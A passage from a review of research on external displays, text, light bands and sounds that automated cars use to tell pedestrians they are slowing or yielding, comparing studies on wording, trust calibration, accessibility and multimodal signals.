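The two kinds of braking looked alike at first. A yielding car slowed at 2.43 m/s² and one joining the queue at 1.52 m/s². After two seconds, their positions differed by less than 2 m, and their speeds were 31 and 37 km/h respectively. But the car joining the queue would reach the participant's path 1.8 s after that, still doing 27 km/h.

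Many people crossed as soon as the gap opened, which was safe if they were quick. Crossings that began while the car was between 39 and 6 m away are more informative, because those people had to judge what the braking meant.

| Signal | Car yielding to the pedestrian | Car slowing for the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

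People could partly tell the two situations apart, since about twice as many crossed in front of the car that was yielding. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both. When the car was slowing for the light, 14 trials ended in a collision, 11 of them after flashing headlights. Collisions occurred in 6% of these trials with flashing headlights and under 1% of those with the light band or no signal. These rates are rough because all 14 collisions involved the same five people, and 13 occurred in the first two of each person's three blocks. As the trials went on, people took longer to set off in front of yielding cars that had flashed. Lee and colleagues interpret this as people learning not to rely on the flash alone.

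A sign reading "SLOWING" on the second car would have been true in all of these trials, but a pedestrian who took it to mean "stopping for me" would have been wrong in one out of five. The reliability of a signal therefore depends on what people conclude from it.

Showing the message only when the car has decided to yield, as in the rules above, avoids misleading signals in queues and at traffic lights. But if two pedestrians are standing 15 m apart on the same pavement, a car stopping for the second will pass the first with its message on. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching people that a signal may be meant for someone else, though a mark on the road at the planned stopping point might make this unnecessary.

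### Three sessions in five days

An hour in a simulator gives people little time to form a habit. Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, tested people with a real car in three sessions within five days. They recruited 21 people aged 21 to 26 and analysed 17, because three had discovered that the "automated" car had a hidden driver and one did not finish. The car approached at 20 km/h and either drove past or began to brake 22 m away, stopping about 1 m from the participant. As in de Clercq's experiment, participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross.

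In each session, an ordinary car with a visible driver and no display approached four times, and then the supposedly automated car approached twenty times. For seven people, this car had a steady light that showed only that it was automated. For the other ten, the part of the light band nearest to them also lit up when the car detected them, and pulsed if it was yielding.

| Share of the approach over which people felt safe, yielding cars | First session | Second session | Third session |
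|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car with a light | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Ordinary car without a display | 70% | 80% | 84% |

The automated car's advantage was reliable in the first session but had almost disappeared by the second. Some of it may not have come from the light, because people always met the ordinary car first, while they were still getting used to the task. The rest of the pattern matches the Leeds studies without a display, in which people learned how a car braked by watching it.

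The pulsing light seems to have helped at short range. By the third session, the people who saw it felt safe in every trial once the yielding car was within 10 m, whereas confidence still dipped at about 5 m among those who saw only the steady light. But the two lights did not differ reliably over the whole approach, and the groups were very small.

In *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in virtual reality in Germany and 28 people online in Germany and the United States encounter automated vehicles on three days within a week. When participants repeatedly encountered cars that pulsed a light while yielding, their trust, understanding and perceived safety rose and their mental effort fell. The American participants tended to take more risks when crossing.

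The signals in Joisten's study were always truthful, so participants were right to grow more confident. This means the study cannot show whether they were still looking for signs of braking on the third day. A false signal in the last session would have shown this, although with a real car the researchers would have had to measure button presses rather than let anyone step out.

### What a trust rating can show

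Most studies of external interfaces ask people how much they trust the vehicle, and the ratings nearly always go up when it has a display. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, report higher trust along with earlier and more confident crossing. Trust ratings from deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing pedestrians also rose in Xu and colleagues' study. Higher trust is good only to the extent that the vehicle deserves it, which the ratings don't measure.

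Trust ratings can fall after people see signals that prove wrong. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people films of a car with a light bar in its windscreen, driving through a car park at 15 km/h. Viewers said whether they would still walk across an empty parking space in front of it. Their average trust rose from 4.75 out of 7 at the start to 5.32 after 18 trials with correct signals. It fell to 4.04 after 18 more trials, in six of which the signal did not match what the car did.

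Trust moved in the right direction both times, but we can't tell whether it moved far enough. The signal was right in two thirds of the last 18 trials, and no point on the seven-point scale corresponds to that level of reliability. The same problem makes the age groups hard to compare. People aged 65 and over gave higher trust ratings (5.17 on average) than those aged 18 to 40 (4.29), and their ratings of the signal's usefulness fell less after the errors. The older group may have been too trusting, or the younger group too sceptical. Or the signal may have been more useful to the older group, since it can make up for failing eyesight or slower judgement.

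The wording of the question also affects how trust results should be read. Kaleefathullah and colleagues asked people how far they trusted "the behavior and appearance of the automated vehicle", which covers the braking, the light and the look of the car. Holländer and colleagues asked about the display and the car separately, and found that confidence in both fell when the display was wrong. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) found that people were more cautious about crossing in front of an automated vehicle than their general trust in such vehicles would suggest.

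A single trust rating at the end of an encounter also misses how trust changed during it. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), people trusted vehicles more overall when the vehicles displayed their intended path. But nine participants said they could not read the display quickly enough when a vehicle changed from one state to another, which lowered their trust at the point when a pedestrian decides whether to go.

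To measure calibration, researchers have to vary how often the signal is right and see whether people's behaviour changes with it. They could give one group a signal that is always right, another a signal that is right 95% of the time, and a third a signal that is right 80% of the time, then record how often people in each group step out before the braking is visible. If the groups behaved alike, their trust would be poorly calibrated, even if their ratings looked sensible. Kaleefathullah's experiment tested one level of reliability and Lee's tested another, but their signals, instructions and traffic differed too much to combine the results into such a test.

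### Messages that keep people watching the car

State messages might do more than instructions to keep people checking the car, as John D. Lee hopes. Pedestrians can check "SLOWING" against the car's movement, but that movement doesn't directly confirm or refute "WALK".

The Leeds light doesn't fit this argument well. Participants had read that it meant the car was yielding, which makes it a state message, yet a third of them still stepped into the road in response to it. Once people have learned that a light means the car is stopping, they can cross without looking for the braking, much as they would with the word "WALK".

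The evidence from roads with more than one lane is stronger. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed a virtual four-lane street in front of several automated cars. The cars showed no message, a state message such as "BRAKING", or an instruction such as "WALK". People were misled mainly by the signal of a car yielding in one lane when they had to deal with traffic in another. When the cars in the two lanes showed different signals, instructions caused more misjudgements than state messages.

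State messages took more effort to use. People looked longer at the display on the car in front of them and looked more at cars in the other lane. Ye and colleagues count both as signs of distraction, but some of the looking at the other lane may have been useful, because pedestrians are most likely to forget the car there. Most participants studied or worked in transport, so other people might misjudge more often with either kind of message.

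A display can lengthen or shorten the time people spend watching a vehicle before they cross. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), a virtual-reality study, an "environment-aware" display led people to watch the nearer vehicle longer before crossing and then cross its lane faster. A projected display led them to watch it for less time. Watching longer did not reliably improve the study's safety measures, so watching the vehicle may be necessary for crossing safely, but it is not enough by itself.

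Tying the signal to the brakes probably does more than wording to let pedestrians check it. If the message cannot come on until the car has measurably begun to slow, only a faulty sensor or display could light it on a car still at full speed, which is the failure that misled people in Leeds. De Clercq's results suggest that waiting for braking to begin loses little of the signal's benefit. A display that changed as braking began gave people about three quarters of the benefit of one that changed a second earlier, a loss of 0.3 s. Waiting until 1.3 s after braking began lost another half a second.

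A vehicle that signals when it starts braking can still mislead pedestrians in the way Lee and colleagues tested. Because the vehicle really is braking, a pedestrian has to check where it will stop, which takes longer than checking whether it is slowing.

Experience will not reliably teach pedestrians to be careful about trusting these signals. Participants in Leeds became more careful after one false signal, and Lee's participants did so when one signal in five was misleading. Vehicles allowed on public roads should give false signals far less often, so most pedestrians would go years without seeing one, and their trust would grow with each correct signal. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend educating the public about what the signals do and do not guarantee, but that education would have to counter the trust built up over thousands of crossings where the signal was correct.

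## Choosing the words and symbols

A display that comes on only when a car is braking for a pedestrian must still be understandable within a few seconds. Designers disagree about whether it should describe what the car is doing ("STOPPING") or tell the pedestrian what to do ("WALK"). They have argued less about how technical the wording can be, although a pedestrian who doesn't know the word "decelerating" learns nothing from it.

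Researchers usually call instructions "egocentric" and state messages "allocentric", based on the pedestrian's point of view. These labels are easier to mix up than "instruction" and "state message", because engineers often call the automated car the "ego vehicle" and researchers don't always apply the labels in the same way. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019), in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, counted Nissan's "After you" as both kinds. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces: Effects of message perspective*, counted it as a state message, although two of the researchers worked on both papers.

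### Why people find instructions clearer

Experiments with photographs mostly favour instructions. In the 2019 survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed people online a photo of a car with a text panel on its bumper and asked whether they would feel safe to cross in front of it. Of the 1,319 people whose answers they kept, 81% felt safe when the panel showed "WALK" in white letters and 66% when it showed "WILL STOP". Green letters raised these figures to 86% and 70%, and red letters lowered them to 64% and 57%.

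Eisma and colleagues timed 103 master's students in Delft as they looked at photos of a car and pressed a key to show whether they could cross. The students agreed most about "WALK" and "DON'T WALK", and took longest over "BRAKING" and "STOP". They rated the clarity of "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" at about 9 out of 10, "DRIVING" at 7.6 and "BRAKING" at 7.2. In two thirds of the trials they also had to remember two or five digits, which hardly changed their decisions.

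"GO" and "STOP" could refer to either the car or the pedestrian. Most students assumed the words were meant for them, so they crossed for "GO" and waited for "STOP". A car that showed "STOP" to show that it was stopping would therefore have kept most of them at the kerb. In an earlier online study with red letters, most people took "STOP" to mean that the car would stop, perhaps because the letters reminded them of brake lights. Eisma and colleagues recommend avoiding both words.

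Two explanations have been proposed for why instructions do better than messages about what the car is doing. The first is that people find it easier to start from their own point of view. With a message about the car, they must first work out what the car will do and then what that means for them. The second is that "BRAKING" doesn't tell pedestrians why the car is braking, and it could be braking for something else. A better message about the car could remove the second problem but not the first.

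Some pedestrians say they want to be told what to do. In the interviews for *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, a 49-year-old hard-of-hearing woman said lights alone showed what the car was doing but not what she should do. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a 2023 review, also concludes that people prefer direct instructions.

### What the clarity scores leave out

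In these experiments, a message is "clear" if people agree on whether to cross. That measure suits instructions, because people who obey an instruction all do the same thing. A state message such as "BRAKING" leaves the decision to the pedestrian, so sensible people may understand it and still decide differently.

The photos also show only one car and one pedestrian, so the study does not cover the risks that an instruction reaches the wrong person or that a second car appears. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest "SAFE TO CROSS" instead of "WALK", if the car's sensors can establish that the crossing is safe. However, "SAFE TO CROSS" is a stronger claim than "WALK", because it implies that the whole road is safe, including any part hidden from the car's sensors.

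In the experiments with one pedestrian and one car, instructions were less open to misunderstanding than messages about the car's state. Tran and colleagues report that the consensus in the field is the opposite. That consensus has better support on busier roads, where Ye and colleagues found that instructions led to more misjudgements when cars in neighbouring lanes showed different signals.

Telling pedestrians what to do also raises a liability problem. Bazilinskyy and colleagues call the choice of message a dilemma, because the messages people find clearest are also the most likely to cause legal trouble if someone obeys them and is hit. They quote Volvo and Melissa Cefkin of Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, who both advise against instructing other road users. A 2018 technical report from ISO also favours showing the vehicle's state or intention. In the focus groups with deaf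 and hard-of-hearing people, a human-factors researcher said that "the choice has to be down to the pedestrian."

The legal argument is a prediction about how courts will rule, and messages about the car's state carry some of the same risk. A car that shows "STOPPED" and then rolls forward also misleads people. But its manufacturer has to vouch only for the car's own movement, which the car can measure and control.

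Explaining a state message can also make it easier to understand. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) reports that people understood an automated car's intentions more easily once researchers had explained the reasoning behind its display, and then hesitated no more than they did in front of a car with a human driver. But nobody can brief every visitor to a city, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that people under stress tend to fall back on their first habits.

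### A comparison of 227 texts

Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2022) compared far more wordings in *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*. They took 47 texts from research papers, patents and concept cars, translated each into Spanish, and added variations such as "OK TO WALK" and "CAR WILL NOT GO". Each text appeared in white capitals on the bumper of the same photographed car, which had a visible driver. Each participant saw a random 80 of the 227 texts and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how willing they were to cross.

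The researchers recruited 1,438 people online in early 2022 and paid them 35 US cents each. They removed 530, including people who hadn't read the instructions or finished the task. The remaining 908 people lived in 54 countries, and 475 lived in Venezuela.

"CONTINUE PLEASE" made people more willing to cross than any other text, followed by "PASS PLEASE" and "YOU CAN CONTINUE". "DO NOT WALK PLEASE" made them least willing, followed closely by "I AM ACCELERATING" and "DON'T PASS". On average, people gave ratings closer to one end of the scale for instructions than for state messages of the same length, and answered about a quarter of a second faster.

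However, some state messages did nearly as well as instructions. "VEHICLE STOPS" ranked just below "WALK" and above "GO", "PROCEED" and "YOU MAY PROCEED". "CAR STOPS" was close behind, and "I AM ACCELERATING" discouraged people more than "DON'T WALK" did. These messages all tell pedestrians whether the car will stop, which is their main question. Messages about slowing, braking or waiting scored near the middle of the scale.

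| Text on the bumper | Average willingness to cross (0–100) | Spread of answers (standard deviation) | Median time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YIELDING | 46 | 22 | 4.9 s |
| CAR SLOWS DOWN | 55 | 25 | 4.7 s |
| I'M SLOWING DOWN | 51 | 26 | 5.0 s |
| BRAKE | 54 | 26 | 4.2 s |
| WAITING | 51 | 31 | 4.2 s |
| WON'T GO | 48 | 33 | 5.2 s |

"YIELDING" and "WON'T GO" both averaged near 50, but for different reasons. The answers to "YIELDING" had the smallest spread in the table, so most people were unsure. The answers to "WON'T GO" had a much larger spread, because some people were fairly confident that they could cross and others that they couldn't. They probably disagreed about whether the message meant that the car or the pedestrian wouldn't go. Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that messages with "won't" or "not" about the car were often confusing.

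A message can reasonably leave people unsure whether to cross. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that a car without full knowledge of the road should describe its state and let people decide what to do, as long as they understand the message. By that standard, "SLOWING" suits a car that is still doing 30 km/h, when nobody should feel certain about stepping out. "STOPPED" can give more confidence once the car has stopped, but the comparison doesn't show how much more, because the researchers left it out along with other texts that didn't fit a car approaching a crossing.

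The comparison is limited as evidence about streets because people looked at a still photo and couldn't check "CAR SLOWS DOWN" against the car's movement. Answers from paid online participants are also noisy, so the order of the texts is more reliable than the exact scores. In the 2019 survey, for example, between 17% and 20% of people said they would feel safe crossing in front of a car that showed "DON'T WALK" or "WON'T STOP".

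### "SLOWING", "YIELDING", "BRAKING", "DECELERATING" and "AUTOMATED MODE"

None of the 227 texts was "DECELERATING", "AUTOMATED MODE" or "SLOWING" on its own, so the interpretations below are partly inferred. The last column assumes a panel of fixed width on which pedestrians can read "SLOWING" from at most 30 m. Longer texts need smaller letters, so pedestrians must be closer to read them.

| Wording | What an untrained reader probably takes from it | What it leaves open | Readable from |
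|---|---|---|---|
| SLOWING | The car is losing speed | Whether it will stop, and for whom | 30 m |
| BRAKING | The car is using its brakes | Why, and whether it will stop | 30 m |
| YIELDING | The car is giving way, if the reader knows the word | To whom | 26 m |
| DECELERATING | The same as "SLOWING", if the reader knows the word | The same as "SLOWING" | 18 m |
| AUTOMATED MODE | A computer is driving, or some feature is switched on | Whether the car is slowing at all | 15 m |

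"YIELDING" is the most precise of the five words for a car that is giving way, but many people may not understand it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how long people take to answer from the text's length and whether it is an instruction. "BRAKE" took about as long as predicted, while "YIELDING" took half a second longer. The Spanish version, "DEJÁNDOLE CRUZAR" ("letting you cross"), ranked far higher, close to "VEHICLE STOPS". Most participants used Spanish-language browsers, so native English speakers would probably do better with "YIELDING". Unlike the English word, the Spanish phrase also mentions the reader's crossing.

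"DECELERATING" gives pedestrians no more information than "SLOWING" and delays their response. In the worked stop, "SLOWING" is readable one second after braking starts, when the car is 30 m from the pedestrian. "DECELERATING" becomes readable after 2.3 seconds, when the car is 18 m away. In the 2022 comparison, each extra character also added about 0.06 seconds to people's response time, or about 0.3 seconds for the five extra letters. The two delays total about 1.6 seconds, more than a quarter of the six-second stop.

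Xu and colleagues heard similar complaints about the spoken message "I'm deaccelerating". A 77-year-old man with severe hearing loss could make out "stopped" but not the longer word. Other participants wanted simpler phrasing that they could understand quickly, and the researchers recommend "slow" or "slow down" instead. Their text panel already used plain words. It read "DRIVING", "YIELDING" and "STOPPED" in the focus-group films, and "SLOWING" replaced "YIELDING" in the virtual-reality experiment.

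The words "AUTOMATED MODE" explain why nobody is steering, which few people at the kerb want to know, but they don't show whether the car will stop. In the Braunschweig experiment, people felt less safe with a steady light that showed only that the van was automated than with no light. A company that wants to show who is driving can use plainer wording. Rouchitsas and Alm describe panels from the start-up Drive.ai that read "Person Driving" beside a picture of a chauffeur when a human was at the wheel.

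Of the five, "SLOWING" is the best choice for a car that is still moving. It is short, it describes something pedestrians can see, and it doesn't promise a stop. The 2022 comparison suggests that "CAR IS STOPPING" or "CAR STOPS" would reassure people more, but either would mislead them more seriously than "SLOWING" if the car then had to abandon the stop.

### People who cannot read the words

In the 2019 survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues also asked 1,466 people about 28 pictures and videos of displays from car makers and technology companies. Most people found text clearest. People from English-speaking countries rated the English texts clearer than people from other countries did, but both groups found texts clearer than lights and symbols. In the 2022 comparison, Spanish speakers responded more strongly to Spanish texts than to their English equivalents.

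Manufacturers could use the local language, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues think they are unlikely to build a different display for each country. The 2018 ISO report also asks manufacturers to use the same style of signal, so that people don't see different messages on different cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that people could quickly learn a few basic English words such as "WALK". That seems plausible for "STOPPED" too, since most learners of English learn "stop" early. "YIELDING" would take more teaching.

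A translation that keeps a message's meaning may still change how people respond to it. In an experiment that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, Chinese participants complied more with a polite message than with a dominant one, while German participants did not.

Even people who know the language need time to read a written message. One participant told Xu and colleagues that reading slowed her reactions, though she accepted the delay for safety. Others suggested that symbols would work better for children, people who cannot read and people who don't speak the language.

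### When a walking figure becomes an instruction

Symbols avoid the language problem, but people easily take a picture of a pedestrian as advice. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 32 participants took the walking figure that way, although the researchers had left out the colours and outlines of traffic signs so that nobody would mistake it for one. Bellet and colleagues deliberately used a similar figure to tell people they could cross.

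A walking figure depicts a pedestrian, so it is hard to interpret as a statement about the car. Pedestrians are also used to obeying the same figure on traffic lights, and many of Xu's participants liked it for that reason. Nineteen ranked the light strip with the figures first and 12 ranked the strip with text first, although the average ranks were equal. One woman who relied mainly on the car's movement said the walking figure "helped me and made my decision". Relying on the figure to decide is risky when another car is coming, though it is useful at an empty crossing.

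Designers could draw the car instead, but people find such icons harder to understand. Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt (2022), in *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, showed 85 people aged 18 to 78 a photo of a car with one of six icons on its grille and asked whether they could cross. One pair of icons referred to the pedestrian, one to the car, and one could refer to either. In each pair, one icon meant that the car was giving way, and its crossed-out version meant that it was not. The researchers had revised the icons in three rounds of pretests to make them equally easy to understand.

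The pedestrian icons still did far better. On a scale from 0 (random answers) to 100 (all answers correct), they scored 95 and 93, while the car icons scored 51 and 40. A score of 40 means that about 30% of people answered wrongly. People who got the crossed-out car icon wrong answered that they could cross in front of a car that wasn't giving way. People also took about a second longer to answer with the car icons, as much time as a display saves in most of the crossing experiments.

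The clearest display without words in the 2019 survey was a zebra crossing projected onto the road, but it too invites people to cross. Lights were much less clear, and some people mistook displays without text for sensors. Xu and colleagues would avoid figures that look like traffic signs unless a public campaign explains them or regulators make automated vehicles part of the traffic-signal system.

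### One message for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Drivers and cyclists also see a car's display. "WALK" doesn't help a driver waiting to turn, and a cyclist may think the car is giving way to someone else. *eHMI for All* (2026) reports a virtual-reality test of one signal for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Forty people aged 21 to 30 each took all three roles. They crossed a two-lane road on foot, rode a stationary bicycle past a junction where automated cars were turning across their path, and used a steering wheel and pedals to turn left at a junction.

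An automated car gave way in every scene, either with no signal or with a blinking cyan band on all four sides. Some scenes had bystanders, and others had a cyclist or pedestrian who crossed the participant's path.

| Measure (average) | No signal | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, all roles (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Ease of understanding, all roles (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Trust, all roles (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
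| Seconds before drivers entered the junction | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| Seconds before cyclists entered the junction | 18.8 | 20.2 |

The band improved these ratings by similar amounts in all three roles, and the researchers conclude that one design can serve everyone. Its effect on behaviour varied more, as drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, pedestrians did not set off any sooner, and cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later. The cyclists may have slowed to watch the band, since they looked at the automated cars more when it was on in two of the three kinds of scene.

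In the drivers' scene, three vehicles were deadlocked because German priority rules required each to wait for another. This resembles the standoff between a vehicle and a pedestrian for which Baumann considered a display essential. The time saved in the deadlock is some evidence for Baumann's view, though it comes from drivers rather than pedestrians.

The paper's main text says that nobody explained the band to participants, but the introduction they read said it would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The study therefore can't show that untrained people understand a blinking band. The automated car also always gave way, so participants never had to distinguish a message that it would let them cross from one that it wouldn't.

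The experiment used a band of light without words, so it does not show which text would suit pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. "SLOWING" describes the car equally well for all three, but each of them still has to work out whom the car is slowing for.

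## Making lights, text and sound agree

A displayed "SLOWING" helps only pedestrians who can read and are looking at the car. Blind people can't see it, and many deaf people can't hear a spoken "slowing". Low sun, a broken lamp or the noise of a pneumatic drill can keep anyone else from seeing or hearing a signal during the few seconds that a stop lasts. A vehicle that uses several kinds of signal can still reach these people, but it gives everyone more to notice and interpret, and its signals can contradict one another.

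### People who miss a channel

A blind pedestrian has to judge by ear whether a car is braking, which is hard with electric cars. In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) simulated electric cars whose tyre noise faded as they slowed and which gave off a low-speed warning sound. Only 20 of the 36 participants said they could hear this clearly, although 25 of the 36 described themselves as having no hearing loss.

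Blind and low-vision people favoured speech over other sounds in a workshop run by Colley, Walch and colleagues (2020), who then tested spoken messages in virtual reality. According to Xu and colleagues, "I'm stopping, you can cross" took less mental effort than "Cross". The longer message gives a reason to cross that a sighted person would get from watching the car. But it also tells people they can cross, and blind pedestrians are the least able to check whether a car in the next lane is stopping too. "I'm stopping" would keep the reason and drop the instruction.

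For people with intellectual disabilities, sound seems to work better with a visual signal than alone. Haimerl and colleagues ran an online survey in which people with and without such disabilities judged films of a car with no signal, a visual signal, a sound, or both. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* reports that sound alone did worse than the visual signal or the combination, and that the combination had a positive effect on quality and inclusion. The survey is better evidence of what people would welcome than of how they would cross.

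One signal can also help pedestrians understand another. In the virtual-reality experiment with deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people described earlier, two sign-language users noticed the voice but didn't understand it. When they could also see the text, both could tell that the voice meant "stopped", and they said this helped them cross.

### What a second signal adds for people who get the first

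Several small experiments favour combining signals. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared 12 designs in virtual reality, built from a smile or an arrow, a human voice or a warning sound, and a car that slowed or kept its speed. Combined signals were more satisfying and improved safety, and the visual part mattered more than the sound. In He and colleagues' virtual reality study, 12 people tried different signals and preferred a symbol with a human-like voice to either alone. Ahn, Lim and Kim (2021) used a car with a hidden driver and found that people understood a combination best.

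The most systematic comparison found no gain. Dey, Senan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal eHMIs*, showed 29 students and university staff 48 films of a car approaching at 50 km/h. The car had three possible signals, which the researchers used in every combination from none to all three:

- a cyan light on the bumper, which pulsed three times every four seconds when the car was yielding and otherwise glowed steadily;
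- a bell, which rang at the same rate when the car was yielding and was otherwise silent;
- a drone, a deep hum whose pitch fell as the car slowed.

Viewers moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross. From six seconds before the car stopped, they were more willing with any signal than with none. Their willingness did not differ reliably between the seven versions with a signal at any point, and neither did their ratings of the experience.

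Dey and colleagues expected combinations to work faster because, according to one psychological theory, people can process sights and sounds in parallel. They explain the result with a theory from learning research that repeating the same information in several forms uses up working memory. The interviews fit this explanation. Fifteen of the 29 viewers said they had focused on one signal and ignored the rest, and 14 called the three together unpleasant, with comments such as "overwhelming" and "chaotic". Eleven found combinations reassuring, usually a light with one sound.

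All three signals together did best in one kind of film, in which the car slowed to 20 km/h and then drove on. In those films, only the full combination made viewers reliably less willing to cross than no signal did. But the car never rang its bell when it was not yielding, so the full combination should have looked and sounded the same as light and drone alone. Viewers may have noticed the missing bell, or the difference may be due to chance.

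The experiment shows that someone who has already received one clear signal gains little from seeing or hearing it again. It could not show how useful a second channel is as a backup, because no viewer needed one. Every viewer had normal or corrected vision and watched the films, which showed only one car, in a silent room. The researchers had also explained each signal and told viewers that they could always trust it.

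In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, adding speech to a car with no visual signal raised its usefulness rating from 0.07 to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2. When the car already had a light, with or without text or a figure, speech added only 0.15 to 0.20. A second channel is therefore useful mostly for people and situations where the first one fails. Pedestrians can also find a second channel more satisfying without responding any faster.

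The findings also depend on which signals researchers pair. *Investigating External Interaction Modality and Design Between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2021) set out to compare six visual options and five sound options, with "no signal" as one option in each set. That makes 30 possible pairings, and most experiments have tried only a few.

### What a noisy street does to sound

The experiment with background noise included the 25 hearing participants and 11 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, all of whom wore hearing aids or implants. Both groups crossed a virtual road in a quiet street, at about 58 decibels, and in a loud one with a market and a construction site, at about 70. Every yielding car displayed a pulsing cyan strip and the word "STOPPING", which changed to "STOPPED". In some trials the car also rang a bell, and in others a voice announced "I'm stopping" and then "I'm stopped".

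Adding a sound to the light and text raised trust from 3.39 out of 5 to 3.67 with a bell and 3.86 with a voice. Neither sound reliably changed when people stepped out or where they looked. The improvement came mainly from the hearing participants, and noise reduced the gains. On a scale from −3 to +3, perceived safety with the voice was 2.00 in the quiet street and 1.24 in the loud one.

Xu and colleagues also recorded who could hear each sound. The last row below combines their individual results.

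| Participants who heard the sound | Hearing, quiet street | Hearing, loud street | Deaf or hard of hearing, quiet street | Deaf or hard of hearing, loud street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | 25 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Voice | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| At least one of them | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In the loud street, about half of the 11 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants heard the bell and about half heard the voice, but they were not all the same people. Three people's hearing aids filtered out the bell as background noise, while others heard the bell but missed the words. Nine of the 11 would have heard at least one signal from a car that used both. One man heard neither sound in either street, and he said he could cross with the visual display alone.

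Participants who heard a sound did not always understand it. Fifteen said the bell had little to do with traffic or that its meaning was unclear. Some of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants caught only part of the spoken message, such as "stop" from "I'm stopped". On its own, "stop" sounds like an order to the pedestrian.

Sound also has a short range. The researchers set the bell and voice to about 65 decibels at a distance of 2 m. In the open, a sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 40 m the voice would be about 39 decibels, far below the noise of even the quiet street. To match that noise at 40 m, the voice would have to reach 84 decibels at 2 m, which would be unpleasantly loud for people at the kerb. Several participants reported that they could not hear the car until it was close.

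Louder cars would also make cities noisier, and more than a fifth of Europeans already live with harmful levels of transport noise. Some of Dey and colleagues' viewers pointed out that pedestrians on a busy street might not know which car a sound came from. A light avoids this problem because people can see which car it is on.

### Three conditions for agreement

Several channels can back one another up only if they agree, which involves three conditions:

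- **Same meaning.** Every channel describes the same fact about the car.
- **Same moment.** The channels change together, and none goes on giving an old message after another has changed.
- **Same vocabulary.** The voice uses the word on the panel, and each light pattern or sound has only one meaning.

The signals in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* partly meet the first condition. "SLOWING" means the same as the spoken "I'm deaccelerating", and "STOPPED" the same as "I'm stopped". The version with a walking figure does not meet it, because some participants took the figure as advice to cross, while the voice described only the car.

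The panel and the voice were out of sync. The panel changed when braking began, but the voice started 1.5 s later and took 1.3 s to finish. In the worked stop from 48 km/h, the voice would end 2.8 s after braking began, with the car about 14 m from the pedestrian and still travelling at 26 km/h. Each spoken message also played only once, so a blind person who reached the kerb two seconds after the car had stopped would hear nothing, while the panel still read "STOPPED".

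Their wording is also a problem, because "deaccelerating" is neither the word on the panel nor one people ordinarily use. The researchers now recommend using the same terms in both channels.

The later experiment with background noise corrected the wording by pairing "STOPPING" with "I'm stopping". It played "I'm stopping" three times, then repeated "I'm stopped" until the person had crossed the first lane. It kept the 1.5 s delay to let the car come closer. On this fixed schedule, the third "I'm stopping" ends 4.75 s after braking begins, which suits the six-second stop. In the harder stop, which takes 4.5 s, the voice would still be saying "I'm stopping" when the panel changed to "STOPPED". Tying each message to the vehicle's state, and cutting it off when the state changes, would prevent this.

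Light has a vocabulary problem across vehicles. Three designs use a cyan strip on the bumper, and each has its own code.

| Design | Driving | Slowing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus-group film (*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*) | Steady | Pulsing | Off |
| Virtual-reality experiments (Xu and colleagues) | Off | Pulsing | Steady |
| Films with light, bell and drone (Dey and colleagues) | Steady | Pulsing | Pulsing |

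A steady strip on a standing car means "I have stopped" in the second design and "I am about to drive" in the third. Someone who learned the second design could step in front of a car using the third as it moved off. Debargha Dey worked on experiments with both codes, so the mismatch is not due to researchers being unaware of one another. In the first design, a car with a broken lamp looks the same as a car that has stopped.

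Bells have also been given conflicting meanings. In a study by Böckle and colleagues (2017), a bell meant that the vehicle was about to start driving. Dey and colleagues took their bell from that study, but in their films it meant that the car was yielding.

Even a sound with one meaning can be ambiguous if it resembles something else. Eight viewers of the films were unsure whether the falling pitch of the drone was a signal or just the Doppler effect, the change in pitch that people hear when a sound source moves. The drone fell by more than an octave, whereas the Doppler effect lowers the pitch of a car braking from 50 km/h by about 4%, but few people at a kerb would compare the two.

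### What people follow when signals conflict

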